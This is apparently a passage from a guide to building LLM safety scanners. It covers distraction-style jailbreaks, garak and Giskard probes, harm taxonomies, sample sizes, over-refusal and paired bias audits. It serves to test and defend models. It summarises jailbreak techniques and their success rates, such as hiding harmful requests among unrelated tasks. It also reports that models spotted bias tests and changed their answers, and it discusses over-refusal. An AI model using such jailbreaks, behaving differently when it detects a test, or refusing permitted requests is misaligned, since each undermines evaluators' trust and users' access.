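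It also rests on very little data. Only five of the 78 prompts (6.41%) involved attention shifting, and four of those also used pretending, as did all but two of the 78. Liu and colleagues report average success rates from 69.0% for running a program to 89.5% for translation, but the numbers of attempts imply that the translation figure comes from a single prompt and the program figure from two. The averages cover eight scenarios, including two, political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, in which the model answered even without a jailbreak.

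They attribute the 69.0% rate, the lowest of the ten patterns, to ChatGPT sometimes explaining what the program did without getting to the question hidden in it. A prompt complex enough to make a model overlook that a request is harmful can also make it miss the request entirely.

Later researchers kept the idea and changed what belongs to it. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), in which three researchers again sorted prompts independently, has five categories. *Guarding the Guardrails* names its attention-shifting category as the counterpart of cognitive overload and attention misalignment. That family has four members:

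- harmless and deceptive instructions mixed together
- requests turned into mathematics or split into parts
- requests for code or another technical product that would serve a harmful purpose
- requests buried in a very long prompt

The mixed instructions and the very long prompts fit the definition of distraction well. The other two are closer to disguise, since they change the request itself and don't need surrounding text. Text continuation, one of Liu and colleagues' four patterns, has moved to goal conflict, though the researchers note an overlap. Damianakis and Psounis have no class for distraction. They classify an instruction buried in noise as obfuscation and a request to translate harmful text as manipulation of the instruction.

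A scanner's distraction categories would be more useful if their names described what the prompt contains. "Harmful request among unrelated tasks" and "harmful request in a very long text" could be separate entries, as could harmful requests inside code or translation tasks. A single distraction category would give one middling score to a target that handles long prompts well and mixed tasks badly.

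### Whether "attention" is a mechanism or a metaphor

The word "attention" has a technical meaning in this field, which makes these category names sound more precise than they are. Most current language models contain components called attention heads. As the model processes each piece of text, a head gives a weight to every piece that it can look back on, and the weights add up to 1:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

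A higher weight means the piece contributes more to that head's output. Researchers with access to the model's internals can read these weights. Damianakis and Psounis mention detectors that use attention to spot prompt injection.

Liu and colleagues judged ChatGPT's written answers and did not measure any of this. *Guarding the Guardrails* says that its overload family exploits "computational and attentional limitations", but its evidence consists of conversations and labels. Both studies use "attention" in its everyday sense, as a metaphor for a pattern in the model's behaviour.

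Two other explanations fit that pattern. Wei and colleagues classify an attack that surrounds a harmful request with many random ones as mismatched generalisation. On their account, the model follows the request because safety training contained few prompts like that. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) says that attention shifting gives more weight to the model's objective of continuing text, until this outweighs its safety training. That explanation is much the same as competing objectives.

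Attention weights alone would not show whether lost attention causes the failure. Suppose a head weights every piece of text in a prompt equally. A harmful request of 10 pieces gets 10% of the weight in a prompt of 100 pieces and 1% in a prompt of 1,000, whether or not the model refuses. To show that lost attention causes the failure, researchers would have to restore the weight on the harmful words and see whether the refusals come back. They would also need to compare the prompt with an equally long one that the model does refuse.

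Distraction attacks can work whatever the explanation for them. In Wei and colleagues' tests on 32 harmful prompts, the attack with many random requests succeeded on 44% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3. Role-play attacks almost never worked on Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against them. These models are old, but the results show why distraction needs its own tests. Someone who tried only role-play would have thought Claude v1.3 was very hard to jailbreak.

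### Irrelevant text that lowers accuracy or raises cost

"Distraction" also refers to irrelevant text that makes a model answer a harmless request wrongly or at greater length. The best-known example is CatAttack, from *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) added short sentences to mathematics problems without changing the problems' meaning. One sentence gave general financial advice, another gave trivia about cats, and the third was a question that suggested a wrong answer.

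DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, was tested on 225 problems. Its error rate was 1.5% on the original problems and 4.5% when a wrong answer with any of the three sentences added counted as a failure. For a smaller model trained on R1's answers, the combined rate was 8.0%, about 2.8 times that model's rate on the original problems.

The threefold increase for R1 probably overstates the effect of the added text. Three sentences give the model three chances to fail. If each try had the normal 1.5% chance of an error, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be

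1 − (1 − 0.015)³ ≈ 4.4%

Errors on the same problem are unlikely to be independent, so chance may not explain that much. Still, each sentence alone had less effect than the combined figure suggests, from no increase in R1's errors to a doubling. The most effective was the question that suggested a wrong answer, which arguably belongs in a separate category for misleading hints rather than one for irrelevant text.

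Rajeev and colleagues also found that, with the added sentences, 28.0% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as its responses to the original problems, and 16.2% were more than twice as long. Operators usually pay by the token (a word or piece of a word), so a correct answer can still be expensive. The researchers cite another attack that puts decoy problems into documents the model reads, which makes it produce up to 46 times as many tokens. In that case, the second sense of distraction overlaps with prompt injection.

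The effect of a distractor depends heavily on its type. *DAGGER* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems with several kinds of distractor. The most damaging kind added details about people or things related to the subject of the problem, so the model had to work out which quantities mattered. Models specialised in reasoning did better than standard ones but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points of accuracy. They also used about 5.2 times as many tokens as the standard models, but this figure compares the two types of model and does not measure how many tokens the distractors added.

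### Detectors for the two senses

A detector for distraction jailbreaks has to find the answer to one particular request, which may be a small part of a long response. Suppose a prompt contains nine harmless tasks and one harmful one. If the target completes the harmless tasks and skips the harmful one without saying so, a detector that counts every response without a refusal as a hit will wrongly report a jailbreak. If the target refuses one harmless task but completes the harmful one, a detector that searches for refusal phrases will miss the jailbreak. The detector therefore needs the original harmful request as well as the response, and must check whether the target fulfilled that request.

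It also needs a separate verdict for answers that miss the request, as in Liu and colleagues' program prompts. Wei and colleagues recorded such answers as "unclear". If a target fulfils the harmful request in 20 of 100 answers, refuses it in 50 and overlooks it in 30, the attack success rate is 20% overall but 29% (20/70) among the answers that dealt with the request. A more capable model might overlook fewer requests and so give more harmful answers, even if it is no more likely to comply with the requests it notices. Putting a harmless request in the same position would show how often the target finds a hidden request.

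Distraction by irrelevant text calls for different measurements. The detector compares each answer with a known correct one and counts the tokens. The tester runs every problem with and without the added text and calculates two figures:

loss of accuracy = accuracy on the original problems − accuracy with the added text

cost ratio = tokens used with the added text ÷ tokens used on the original problems

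Each version needs several runs, like any other test prompt. A harmful-content detector is no use here because it will always pass a wrong answer to a harmless sum.

Jailbreak and distraction tests are easy to confuse because they share vocabulary. Rajeev and colleagues call a wrong answer "jailbroken", and they use "attack success rate" for both the percentage of errors and the multiple by which errors increase. Their threefold increase should not be listed with ordinary attack success rates. A scanner that includes both kinds of test should give them separate names and report their scores separately.

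### What garak tests under other names

None of the probes in NVIDIA's reference for garak is named after distraction or attention. Several do something similar, judging by their names and stated goals:

| Probe | Stated goal | Resemblance to distraction |
|---|---|---|
| latentinjection.LatentJailbreak | Insert malicious instructions under cover of a translation task | A harmful instruction inside a harmless task |
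| sata.MLM | Disregard the system prompt | A simple side task accompanies the request |
| smuggling.FunctionMasking | Return banned instructions | Apparently hides the request in a program function, like Liu and colleagues' program pattern |
| dra.DRA | Make the model ask and answer its own harmful instructions | Disguises the request for the model to reconstruct |
| divergence.RepeatedToken | Reveal instability with long, repetitive prompts | Overloads the model, but with no harmful request |

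The first four mostly involve disguising a request inside another task. None of them clearly tests the simpler case of a plainly worded harmful request placed among unrelated ones. The gap is wider for the second sense of distraction, because no stated goal mentions irrelevant text, the length of answers or their cost. garak has probes for wrong answers, including some on prime numbers and flight routes, but these rely on difficult or misleading questions.

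Like garak's probes for slurs, these five are spread across different modules. NVIDIA marks only LatentJailbreak and RepeatedToken as defaults, so users may have to select the other three by name. To get a result for distraction, a user would have to group the relevant probes and write new ones for plain requests placed among unrelated tasks.

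## Defining categories of harmful requests

Each test uses a technique to deliver a request, so a grid of tests needs a list of intents as well as techniques. When the intents are harmful requests, designers usually take them from company usage policies, laws, earlier datasets or a panel of experts. Each source has typical gaps, and a scanner that relies on only one will have that source's gaps.

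### Where the lists come from

An AI company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its models. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares 16 usage policies from nine developers with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. None of the companies prohibited using AI to undermine workers' rights or make their jobs worse, although a 2023 US executive order raised both concerns. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically mentioned non-consensual nudity. Every company covered harassment, but none listed more than six of the 11 kinds found across the usage policies. OpenAI's 2024 policy dropped two categories that were in its 2023 version, on depicting violence and on military uses.

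Laws cover effects on society more than company policies do, but they tend to be less specific. Government documents often leave out narrower risks that company policies list, such as the promotion of self-harm. Laws also impose no duties for many of the risks they mention. EU rules touch on 23 of the 45 mid-level categories in the researchers' scheme, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. Testers in other countries may not want some legal categories at all. Chinese rules cover "undermining national unity", for example, and the researchers regard forcing companies to avoid such content as censorship. Laws also change. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, so test categories based on it no longer have their original legal basis.

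Reusing earlier datasets saves work but also carries over what their makers overlooked. SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, combines eight public datasets, but Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *AIR-Bench 2024* that it covered only 32 of the same 45 categories. Neither SALAD-Bench nor the two other benchmarks they checked had tests for automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, even though all three jurisdictions regulate such decisions.

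A panel of experts can add risks that no document mentions, but its members have to agree. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open working group at MLCommons, made up mostly of researchers and engineers, chose its hazards by consensus. The group wanted a minimum standard for every country and applied the same rules everywhere, which makes it hard to include harms that matter mainly in one place. Its first full version has a category for hate but none for social bias or misinformation in general.

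### Four lists, from five categories to 314

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, started from company policies. They had GPT-4 summarise the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then used the summary as a guide for writing 510 harmful behaviours by hand. They sorted the behaviours by subject into seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, illegal activities, and general harm. They also sorted them by function:

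| Function | Behaviours | What the target receives |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | A request that is complete in itself |
| Copyright | 100 | A request for protected text |
| Contextual | 100 | A request plus background text that it refers to |
| Multimodal | 110 | A request plus an image that it refers to |

Average attack success rates were fairly similar across the seven subjects but varied more by function. They were considerably higher for contextual behaviours and relatively low for copyright, partly because the copyright detector is stricter and counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains the protected text. For the other behaviours, a clear attempt is enough, so malicious code counts even if it doesn't run. The models in that study are now old, but the distinction by function still applies. A scanner that sends only text can use 400 of the 510 behaviours, and if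 it also omits the background text, it loses another 100.

garak's five donotanswer probes come from Do-Not-Answer, a 2023 dataset. Their names refer to discrimination and hateful content, information hazards, malicious uses, misinformation harms, and "human chatbox", which presumably means harms that arise when people treat a chatbot as a person. These categories are very broad, and the probe names say little about what falls inside them. NVIDIA marks none of the five as a default and puts them all in tier 9, alongside a blank test prompt and a number of old jailbreaks.

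The AIR taxonomy is far more detailed. Its makers read every line of the 24 government and company documents and grouped the risks they found into 314 narrow categories, 45 mid-level ones, 16 broader ones and four top-level ones. They avoided using language models for this because a model might invent or distort a rule. The total of 314 is high partly because they created some categories by combining lists. For privacy, they combined eight kinds of violation with nine kinds of data to get 72 categories. For discrimination, they combined three activities with 20 personal characteristics to get another 60. Together these make up 42% of the narrow categories.

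Zeng and colleagues built AIR-Bench from the taxonomy, using language models to draft five to ten prompts for each narrow category and people to revise them. They then added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appeal to an authority, which increased the number of prompts from 1,873 to 5,694. Refusal rates among the 22 models they tested ranged from 15% to 89%.

AILuminate has 12 hazards in three groups:

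| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual | Specialised advice; sexual content |

Its definitions are more useful to a scanner designer than its hazard names, because each definition describes acceptable and unacceptable answers. For example, an answer may describe nonviolent crimes but may not enable, encourage or endorse them. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts in a practice set and another 1,000 in a confidential set used for official grades. Some prompts imitate a user who simply asks, while others imitate one who adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Such an excuse is an attack technique, so the tests for this list of intents also include some attacks.

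AILuminate has since grown into a family of benchmarks that includes the 2026 jailbreak test by Maple and colleagues. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, AILuminate now has 59,624 test prompts and 477 images, and MLCommons has tested 109 models with it. The safety tests are available in English, French and Chinese. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* labels the general chat test v1.0 and grades models on a five-point scale. A good grade means that, within the scope of the test, a model poses no more risk than a reference group of available models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, while reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks "remains sparse".

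### Placing one scam letter in each scheme

Suppose a user asks for a letter telling someone that they have won a prize and must pay a fee to collect it. Judging by the category names and definitions, the request could go in these places:

| Scheme | Closest category | Other possible categories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Illegal activities | General harm; misinformation |
| Do-Not-Answer, as used in garak | Malicious uses | Misinformation harms |
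| AIR | Scams | Phishing; impersonating others; social engineering; furthering any unlawful activity |
| AILuminate | Nonviolent crimes | Privacy or defamation, depending on the answer |

HarmBench has no category for fraud, so a request for a scam letter falls under the catch-all category "illegal activities". If the target model wrote every scam letter but refused every other request in that category, the report would show a moderate attack success rate without showing that all the successes were scam letters.

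The letter is hard to place in AIR because several categories fit it. "Scams" is one of five narrow categories under fraud, in the branch for societal risks. If the letter claims to come from a real lottery company, "impersonating others" also fits. If it is meant to get the recipient's bank password, it could count as phishing or as social engineering, which is in the branch for system and operational risks. The branch for legal risks has a catch-all for helping with anything unlawful, so the letter could appear in three of the four branches. Despite its name, "fraudulent schemes" contains only multi-level marketing and pyramid schemes.

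AILuminate is the easiest to apply to a scam letter because its definition of nonviolent crimes names fraud and scams. But each prompt has one hazard category, while an answer can violate several. If the letter included a real person's bank details, it would also violate privacy. Human annotators decide whether an answer violates any category, not which one, so an answer to a nonviolent-crimes prompt may fail only because it violates a different category.

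Dividing fraud into finer classes doesn't guarantee a place for a prize letter. *Fraud-R1* (2025) has five classes of fraud: fraudulent services, impersonation, phishing scams, fake job postings and online relationships. The letter fits none of these names exactly. The benchmark tests whether a model can resist fraud and phishing, not whether it will refuse to help a fraudster. Two tools could therefore both have a category called "fraud" but use it to measure different abilities.

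A written rule for close cases prevents much of this confusion. For example, the labeller could choose the most specific category that matches the harm to the victim, and use a catch-all only when nothing else fits. Under that rule, the prize letter goes under "scams" in AIR even if it arrives by email. The designer could also allow several labels per prompt, as long as each prompt counts only once in the overall total.

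### A few broad categories or many narrow ones

A short list of categories is easier to read, and people are more likely to apply it consistently, but the average for a broad category can hide a serious weakness. AILuminate's nonviolent crimes category ranges from theft and drug offences to hacking and labour trafficking. If 50 of the category's 1,000 prompts concerned scams and a target model complied with all 50, they would add only five percentage points to the model's failure rate in that category.

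Zeng and colleagues found differences of this kind. Among AIR-Bench prompts on automated decisions, Claude 3 Sonnet refused more than 90% of those about social scoring, profiling and insurance, but fewer than 20% of those about housing and employment. Its overall refusal rate of 70% for automated decisions therefore understates how often it refused prompts about insurance and overstates how often it refused prompts about housing.

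Narrow categories avoid that problem but make it harder to calculate a fair overall score. AIR has 72 categories for privacy and only three for self-harm, so if every category counts equally, privacy has 24 times the weight of self-harm. That ratio comes from pairing every item on one list with every item on another, not from a judgment that privacy is 24 times as important. The taxonomy's makers acknowledge that companies typically don't address all 72 privacy categories separately, but think the detail can help people plan an evaluation.

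A tree of categories lets the designer label each prompt at the narrowest level and report a broader level when the narrow category has too few prompts to support its own figure. The broader figure is useful only if each branch groups closely related harms, so "scams" can be merged with the rest of fraud but not with everything unlawful. The designer must decide separately how to weight the categories in the overall score, based on which failures would do the most damage in the target's setting.

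### How many prompts a rate needs

Narrow categories also need far more prompts in total. A confidence interval shows how uncertain a rate is because the tester used a limited sample. If testers drew many samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples. For an observed rate p from n prompts, its two ends are

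(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table gives the interval for a target that complies with 20% of the harmful prompts in a category, and for one that complies with none.

| Prompts in the category | 20% observed | 0% observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% to 51% | 0% to 28% |
| 30 | 10% to 37% | 0% to 11% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 0% to 4% |
| 1,000 | 18% to 23% | 0% to 0.4% |

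If a target writes scam letters in response to two of ten prompts, its true rate could be low or as high as half. Even if it writes none, the evidence is weak, because a target that complies with a quarter of such requests has about a 6% chance of passing all ten. A hundred prompts are enough to distinguish a serious problem from a small one, but not to rank two targets that comply 18% and 22% of the time. Even a hundred passes leave too much doubt about a harm that must almost never happen.

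The number of separate requests matters more than the number of answers. If a scanner sends ten requests five times each, the 50 answers mostly show how the target handles those ten requests. Treating them as 50 independent tests makes the confidence interval too narrow. Counting reworded versions of a request as independent tests causes the same problem to a lesser degree.

AIR-Bench has about 18 prompts per narrow category, but these are variants of only about six original requests. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused 50% of the prompts on spear phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person) and 100% of those on network intrusion. If each category had 18 independent prompts, the confidence intervals would be 29–71% and 82–100%, and the difference would almost certainly be real. If the variants of a request always got the same result, the effective sample would be six per category, the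 intervals would widen to 19–81% and 61–100%, and the difference could be due to chance.

Longer lists of categories require more prompts and produce more false alarms. Writing a hundred prompts per category would take 1,200 prompts for AILuminate's 12 hazards and 31,400 for AIR's 314 categories. If each AIR category's result had a 95% confidence interval, about 16 of the 314 intervals would be expected to miss the true rate even if every test worked perfectly. The worst figure in such a list will often come from an unlucky sample, so a team should rerun that category with new prompts before acting on the result.

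The formula also assumes that the prompts are a random sample of what people might ask, which they never quite are. MLCommons warns of "considerable variance" in its results, partly because it must choose from an infinite number of possible prompts and partly because automatic detectors make errors. The interval doesn't account for bias in the choice of prompts or for detector errors, so the real uncertainty is larger than the table shows.

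### Requests that are harmful only in context

A bank's fraud team might want a sample scam letter to train its staff. The letter could be identical to one a criminal would ask for, so its wording alone doesn't determine whether the target should write it. Mazeika and colleagues call such requests dual-intent and tried to keep them out of HarmBench. They removed or changed behaviours that many people might want for good reasons, since a developer would be unlikely to block them. This makes a hit easier to interpret, but the test provides little evidence of how a target handles borderline requests, which require judgement.

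Another approach is to put the context into the prompt, as HarmBench's contextual behaviours do by supplying details about a person or several documents to work from. This can make the purpose clearer, and it makes the help more valuable to someone with bad intentions. In a small check, one of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen requests from each of two older datasets and 20 from HarmBench's contextual set. They found answers to about half of the requests from the older datasets, but to none of the contextual ones. A request for a scam letter tailored to one named victim is likewise a more informative test than a request for a generic letter that anyone could copy from a website.

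AILuminate lets an organisation that deploys the target model switch off the hazards for sexual content and specialised advice if such content is not a failure in its product. Under the guidance for borderline cases in other hazard categories, annotators should assume good intentions when a prompt or answer is truly ambiguous, and allow general information that a search engine would provide. A fictional character may encourage a crime, although the model itself may not. But a story that contains a complete, usable scam letter would still be hard to classify, because the guidance also forbids practical help that goes beyond common knowledge.

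Two schemes can include the same category but judge the same answer differently. AILuminate accepts financial, medical, legal or electoral advice if the answer includes a disclaimer, and annotators don't check whether the advice is correct. AIR-Bench's general scoring rule gives no credit for detailed help with a risky request, even with an ethical disclaimer. A target that answers a legal question and recommends seeing a lawyer would pass AILuminate but could fail AIR-Bench. Advice in regulated fields had the lowest refusal rates in AIR-Bench, which may reflect that rule as much as the models' behaviour. Before choosing either test, an organisation needs to decide whether it wants its target to refuse such questions or answer them carefully.

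### Harmless look-alikes and over-refusal

Tests made up only of harmful requests cannot detect over-refusal, the refusal of requests that the target should answer. A target that refuses every request would get a perfect refusal rate on AIR-Bench and no violations on AILuminate, but it would be useless. Zeng and colleagues accept that complete refusal may not be ideal and cite XSTest, a 2023 test suite for exaggerated safety behaviour.

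Finding over-refusal requires harmless look-alikes, which resemble harmful requests in wording or subject but are fine to answer. For the scam letter, these could include a letter warning a relative about prize scams, a list of signs that a letter is fraudulent, or a shop's letter to the real winner of a free prize draw. The shop's letter is an especially good test because it keeps the prize and the cheerful tone and removes only the deception and the fee. The tester then calculates

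over-refusal rate = harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests sent

Here are invented results for three targets, each tested on 100 requests of both kinds:

| Target | Harmful requests refused | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 4 |
| B | 95 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 100 |

C looks best and A and B look equal when they are compared only on harmful requests. Results on the harmless look-alikes suggest that A can usually distinguish a scam from an honest letter, while B seems to react to words such as "prize" and "scam". Ordinary harmless prompts, such as requests for recipes, would probably not reveal this difference, because they rarely contain such words.

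The same problem affects comparisons over time. Stanford AIMS Lab's entry for *AIR-Bench 2024* marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that leading models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Refusal rates could rise because models have better judgement or because they are more cautious about everything, and results on the benchmark's prompts alone don't show which.

Harmless look-alikes need the same categories as the harmful prompts, because a target may answer harmless questions about fraud but refuse ordinary questions about sexual health. Each category also needs about as many look-alikes as harmful prompts. Even if a target answers all ten look-alikes in a category, its true over-refusal rate could be as high as 28%. Dual-intent requests don't belong in either set by default. For example, a bank has to decide whether its assistant should write a sample scam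 letter before that request can be classified as a harmful prompt or a look-alike.

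## Testing for hate speech and social bias

Hate speech and social bias need different tests, though lists of harmful requests often put them side by side. A detector can usually find hate speech in a single answer because the abuse is in the words. Social bias means that a model treats or portrays people differently because of the group they belong to, and often no single answer reveals it. For example, if a bank's assistant politely turns down a loan application because of the applicant's debts, the answer looks fine on its own. Testers can see the bias only if they submit the same application under another name and the assistant approves it.

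### What the tools mean by hate, harassment, toxicity and stereotyping

OpenAI's moderation model, which developers can use as a detector, classifies content as hate if it expresses or encourages hatred of people because of their religion, nationality, race, ethnicity, caste, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Hateful content about any other group, such as OpenAI's example of chess players, counts as harassment. Age isn't on the list, so abuse of old people as a group would presumably also be harassment.

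Other tools categorize the same material differently. LangWatch, a platform for monitoring language models, reproduces a policy for Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, in which harassment includes unlawful discrimination and singling people out for protected characteristics. A report based on that policy could count an attack on someone's religion as harassment, where OpenAI would call it hate. A short description in OpenAI's *Moderation*, a page for a separate tool that uses the same model, lists "discriminatory content" under hate. The full definition doesn't mention unequal treatment, though a user might infer from the short description that the detector can find it.

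Toxicity mostly means rudeness. Perspective, a widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is designed to detect rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion. The forum software company Discourse warns its users that friendly swearing can easily score above the standard model's threshold.

Strands Agents' *Stereotyping Evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building AI agents, fails any answer with biased or stereotypical content against a group. Judging by the definitions, these detectors would probably label five answers as follows:

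| Answer from the target | OpenAI | Perspective | Strands Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slur against a religious group | Hate | Toxic | Stereotyping |
| An insult to chess players | Harassment | Toxic | Unclear |
| A polite claim that women make poor managers | Unclear | Not toxic | Stereotyping |
| Friendly swearing | None | Possibly toxic | Not stereotyping |
| A polite loan refusal | None | Not toxic | Not stereotyping |

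The definitions also differ on answers that mention a stereotype to reject it. Strands Agents counts these as failures. The Llama Guard policy allows discussion of hate that doesn't incite it, so an answer that helps a teacher explain old prejudices could pass under Llama Guard and fail under Strands Agents.

### What garak and Giskard run

The garak module lmrc, one of those with a slur probe, also has probes for bullying and deadnaming. The bullying probe prompts the model for help with repeated threats and denigration. Deadnaming is the use of a name that a person no longer wants. For the module's slur probe, NVIDIA defines failure as using an identity-based slur in a "non-reclaimed way", which excludes cases where members of a group use the word about themselves.

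To test for toxicity, garak includes the small attacking model that its developers trained on earlier failures and eight probes based on the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. Only one of the eight runs by default, and it sends the target an empty prompt or special tokens. Users have to select the others, including the probe for attacks on identity.

All these probes check answers for objectionable content, and none compares answers about different groups. garak has probes that involve CVs, but they hide instructions in the text to test for prompt injection. They don't test whether the target gives equally qualified candidates the same rating.

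Giskard's older stereotype detector, described in *Detectors for LLM models*, generated prompts from the target's name and description, then checked the answers for stereotypes, discriminatory content and biased opinions. It used four requirements and five samples by default. Version 3 replaced that scan with one described in Giskard's *Generators*, in which a language model generates rules suited to the target for eight categories, including "Stereotypes and Discrimination". By default, it generates five rules per category, and each rule becomes a conversation of up to three turns.

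Giskard's *How the Scan Works* explains that a judge then reads each conversation separately and decides whether the target broke the rule. Suppose the rule is that a bank's assistant must not offer worse loan terms because of an applicant's religion. The judge can catch an assistant that gives religion as its reason. If the assistant gives some other reason, the judge would need to see how it answered an otherwise identical applicant of another religion.

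The results are also hard to find in the report. By default, Giskard groups them under harmful content, with tests on subjects such as chemical weapons and copyright. Giskard's catalogue of probes, *Attack categories*, has 11 categories, and none is named for bias or stereotypes.

Giskard's *Stereotypes & Discrimination* suggests comparing answers across demographic contexts by checking whether they have similar meanings. This check could reveal that a model writes warmer references for men, but it could miss a difference in decisions, because a letter approving a loan and a letter declining it may be nearly identical apart from a few words. To compare decisions, a tester should extract the outcome from each answer and compare the outcomes.

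The same page gives an example of gender bias in which a model, asked for the name of a nurse, answers "Sarah". One answer is weak evidence, since most names the model could choose would suggest a gender. If 195 of 200 answers used a woman's name, the pattern would be clear. Someone would still have to decide whether to compare that result with an even split or with the actual share of women among nurses.

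### A paired test of loan decisions

A paired test sends the target two versions of the same request that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name. Suppose a tester writes 200 different loan applications and submits each one under a name associated with group A and a name associated with group B. The target must approve or decline each application and give a reason. Here are invented results for the 200 pairs:

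| | Group B approved | Group B declined |
|---|---|---|
| **Group A approved** | 120 | 30 |
| **Group A declined** | 8 | 42 |

The target approved 150 of the 200 applications from group A (75%) and 128 of the 200 otherwise identical applications from group B (64%), a gap of 11 percentage points. All 400 answers are polite, and every refusal cites income or debt. A detector for hate, toxicity or stereotyping that checks each answer separately would flag none of them, so the report would show an attack success rate of 0%.

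The gap comes entirely from the 38 pairs in which the two decisions differ. If n is the number of pairs, b the number in which only group A was successful and c the number in which only group B was, then

gap = (b − c) ÷ n

95% margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

With b = 30, c = 8 and n = 200, the gap is 11 points and the margin is about 5.8, so the interval runs from 5 to 17 points. If the tester had given each group its own random set of 200 applications, the same approval rates would give a margin of about 9 points. Pairing reduces the uncertainty here because it removes differences between the applications.

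Some of the 38 pairs would differ by chance because answers vary from run to run, so it would be wrong to report them all as discrimination. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, includes a control that replaces a patient's name with another from the same gender and racial group. If such a swap changed 36 loan decisions, 18 in each direction, it would show that the target is unstable even when the group stays the same. The evidence of bias is that the changes between groups A and B mostly go one way, 30 to 8.

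*EQUITRIAGE* also runs a version that changes the patient's stated gender but keeps the name. This helps separate the effect of the gender label from that of the name, which may also suggest age or social class.

### What large paired audits have found

Real gaps can be much smaller than 11 points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models pairs of CVs that differed only in the candidate's name and asked whether to advance each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs with distinctively Black and White names. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so no answer contained anything a toxicity detector could flag.

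GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. A test only for discrimination against the group that has historically suffered it would miss the later models' gaps, so testers should check for gaps in both directions and report which group is favoured.

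A scan with 200 pairs would probably miss gaps of this size. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's rates, about 12 of the 200 pairs would have different decisions, divided roughly 8 to 4, a split that could easily happen by chance. A scan would need about 1,000 pairs to detect a gap like that four times out of five.

Later in 2026, another audit found no clear bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using names that signalled race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for multiple testing. The two audits used different applications and had only one model in common, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it suggests that a gap found in one set-up may not appear in another.

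Models can recognise when they are being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models tied them every time. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. This fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. Results from comparing identical applications side by side are therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat real applicants, who are never identical.

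The models ranked the first-listed candidate 0.11 places higher on average. This effect was larger than any measured for race in the rankings, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. A scanner that always lists group A first could report this effect as bias in favor of group A, so it should vary the order.

To check that their method could find bias, they planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. The method measured a gap of 0.50 places as 0.48. It measured a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval included zero, so it could not distinguish that gap from no gap. Any paired test could use this check. If a tester changes 20 of the 200 loan decisions to disadvantage group B and the scanner still reports no gap, its clean results are weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

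### Associations that appear only across many answers

Paired tests are well suited to finding bias in decisions, but open-ended writing can also contain bias. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Giskard, had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt set one attribute of the main character, such as a high income, and left the rest to the model. Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story.

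The researchers looked for characteristics that appeared together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

lift = share of characters with trait B among those given trait A ÷ share with trait B among all characters

If 4% of all main characters are Jewish but 12% of those given a high income are, the lift is 3. The researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. The association between Jewish characters and high income appeared in 10 of the 23 models. A single story about a rich Jewish character may contain nothing offensive, so a detector that checks one story at a time would probably not flag it.

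In *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation* (Le Jeune and Rivera Campos, 2026), a panel of 247 people in the UK rated 1,580 associations that models had produced and judged 118 of them harmful. Every model produced between 20 and 45 of the harmful associations, and more capable models did no better. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, an established bias benchmark of set questions. A good score on set questions is therefore weak evidence about what a model will write in open-ended generation.

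Testing only in English also misses many harmful associations, since about half of them appeared in no more than two of the ten languages for a given model. Native speakers translated the prompts by hand because automatic translation can lose cultural meaning, so a scanner that machine-translates its English prompts may miss stereotypes that matter to speakers of the other language. The UK panel, which was about 90% White, may also have missed some stereotypes.

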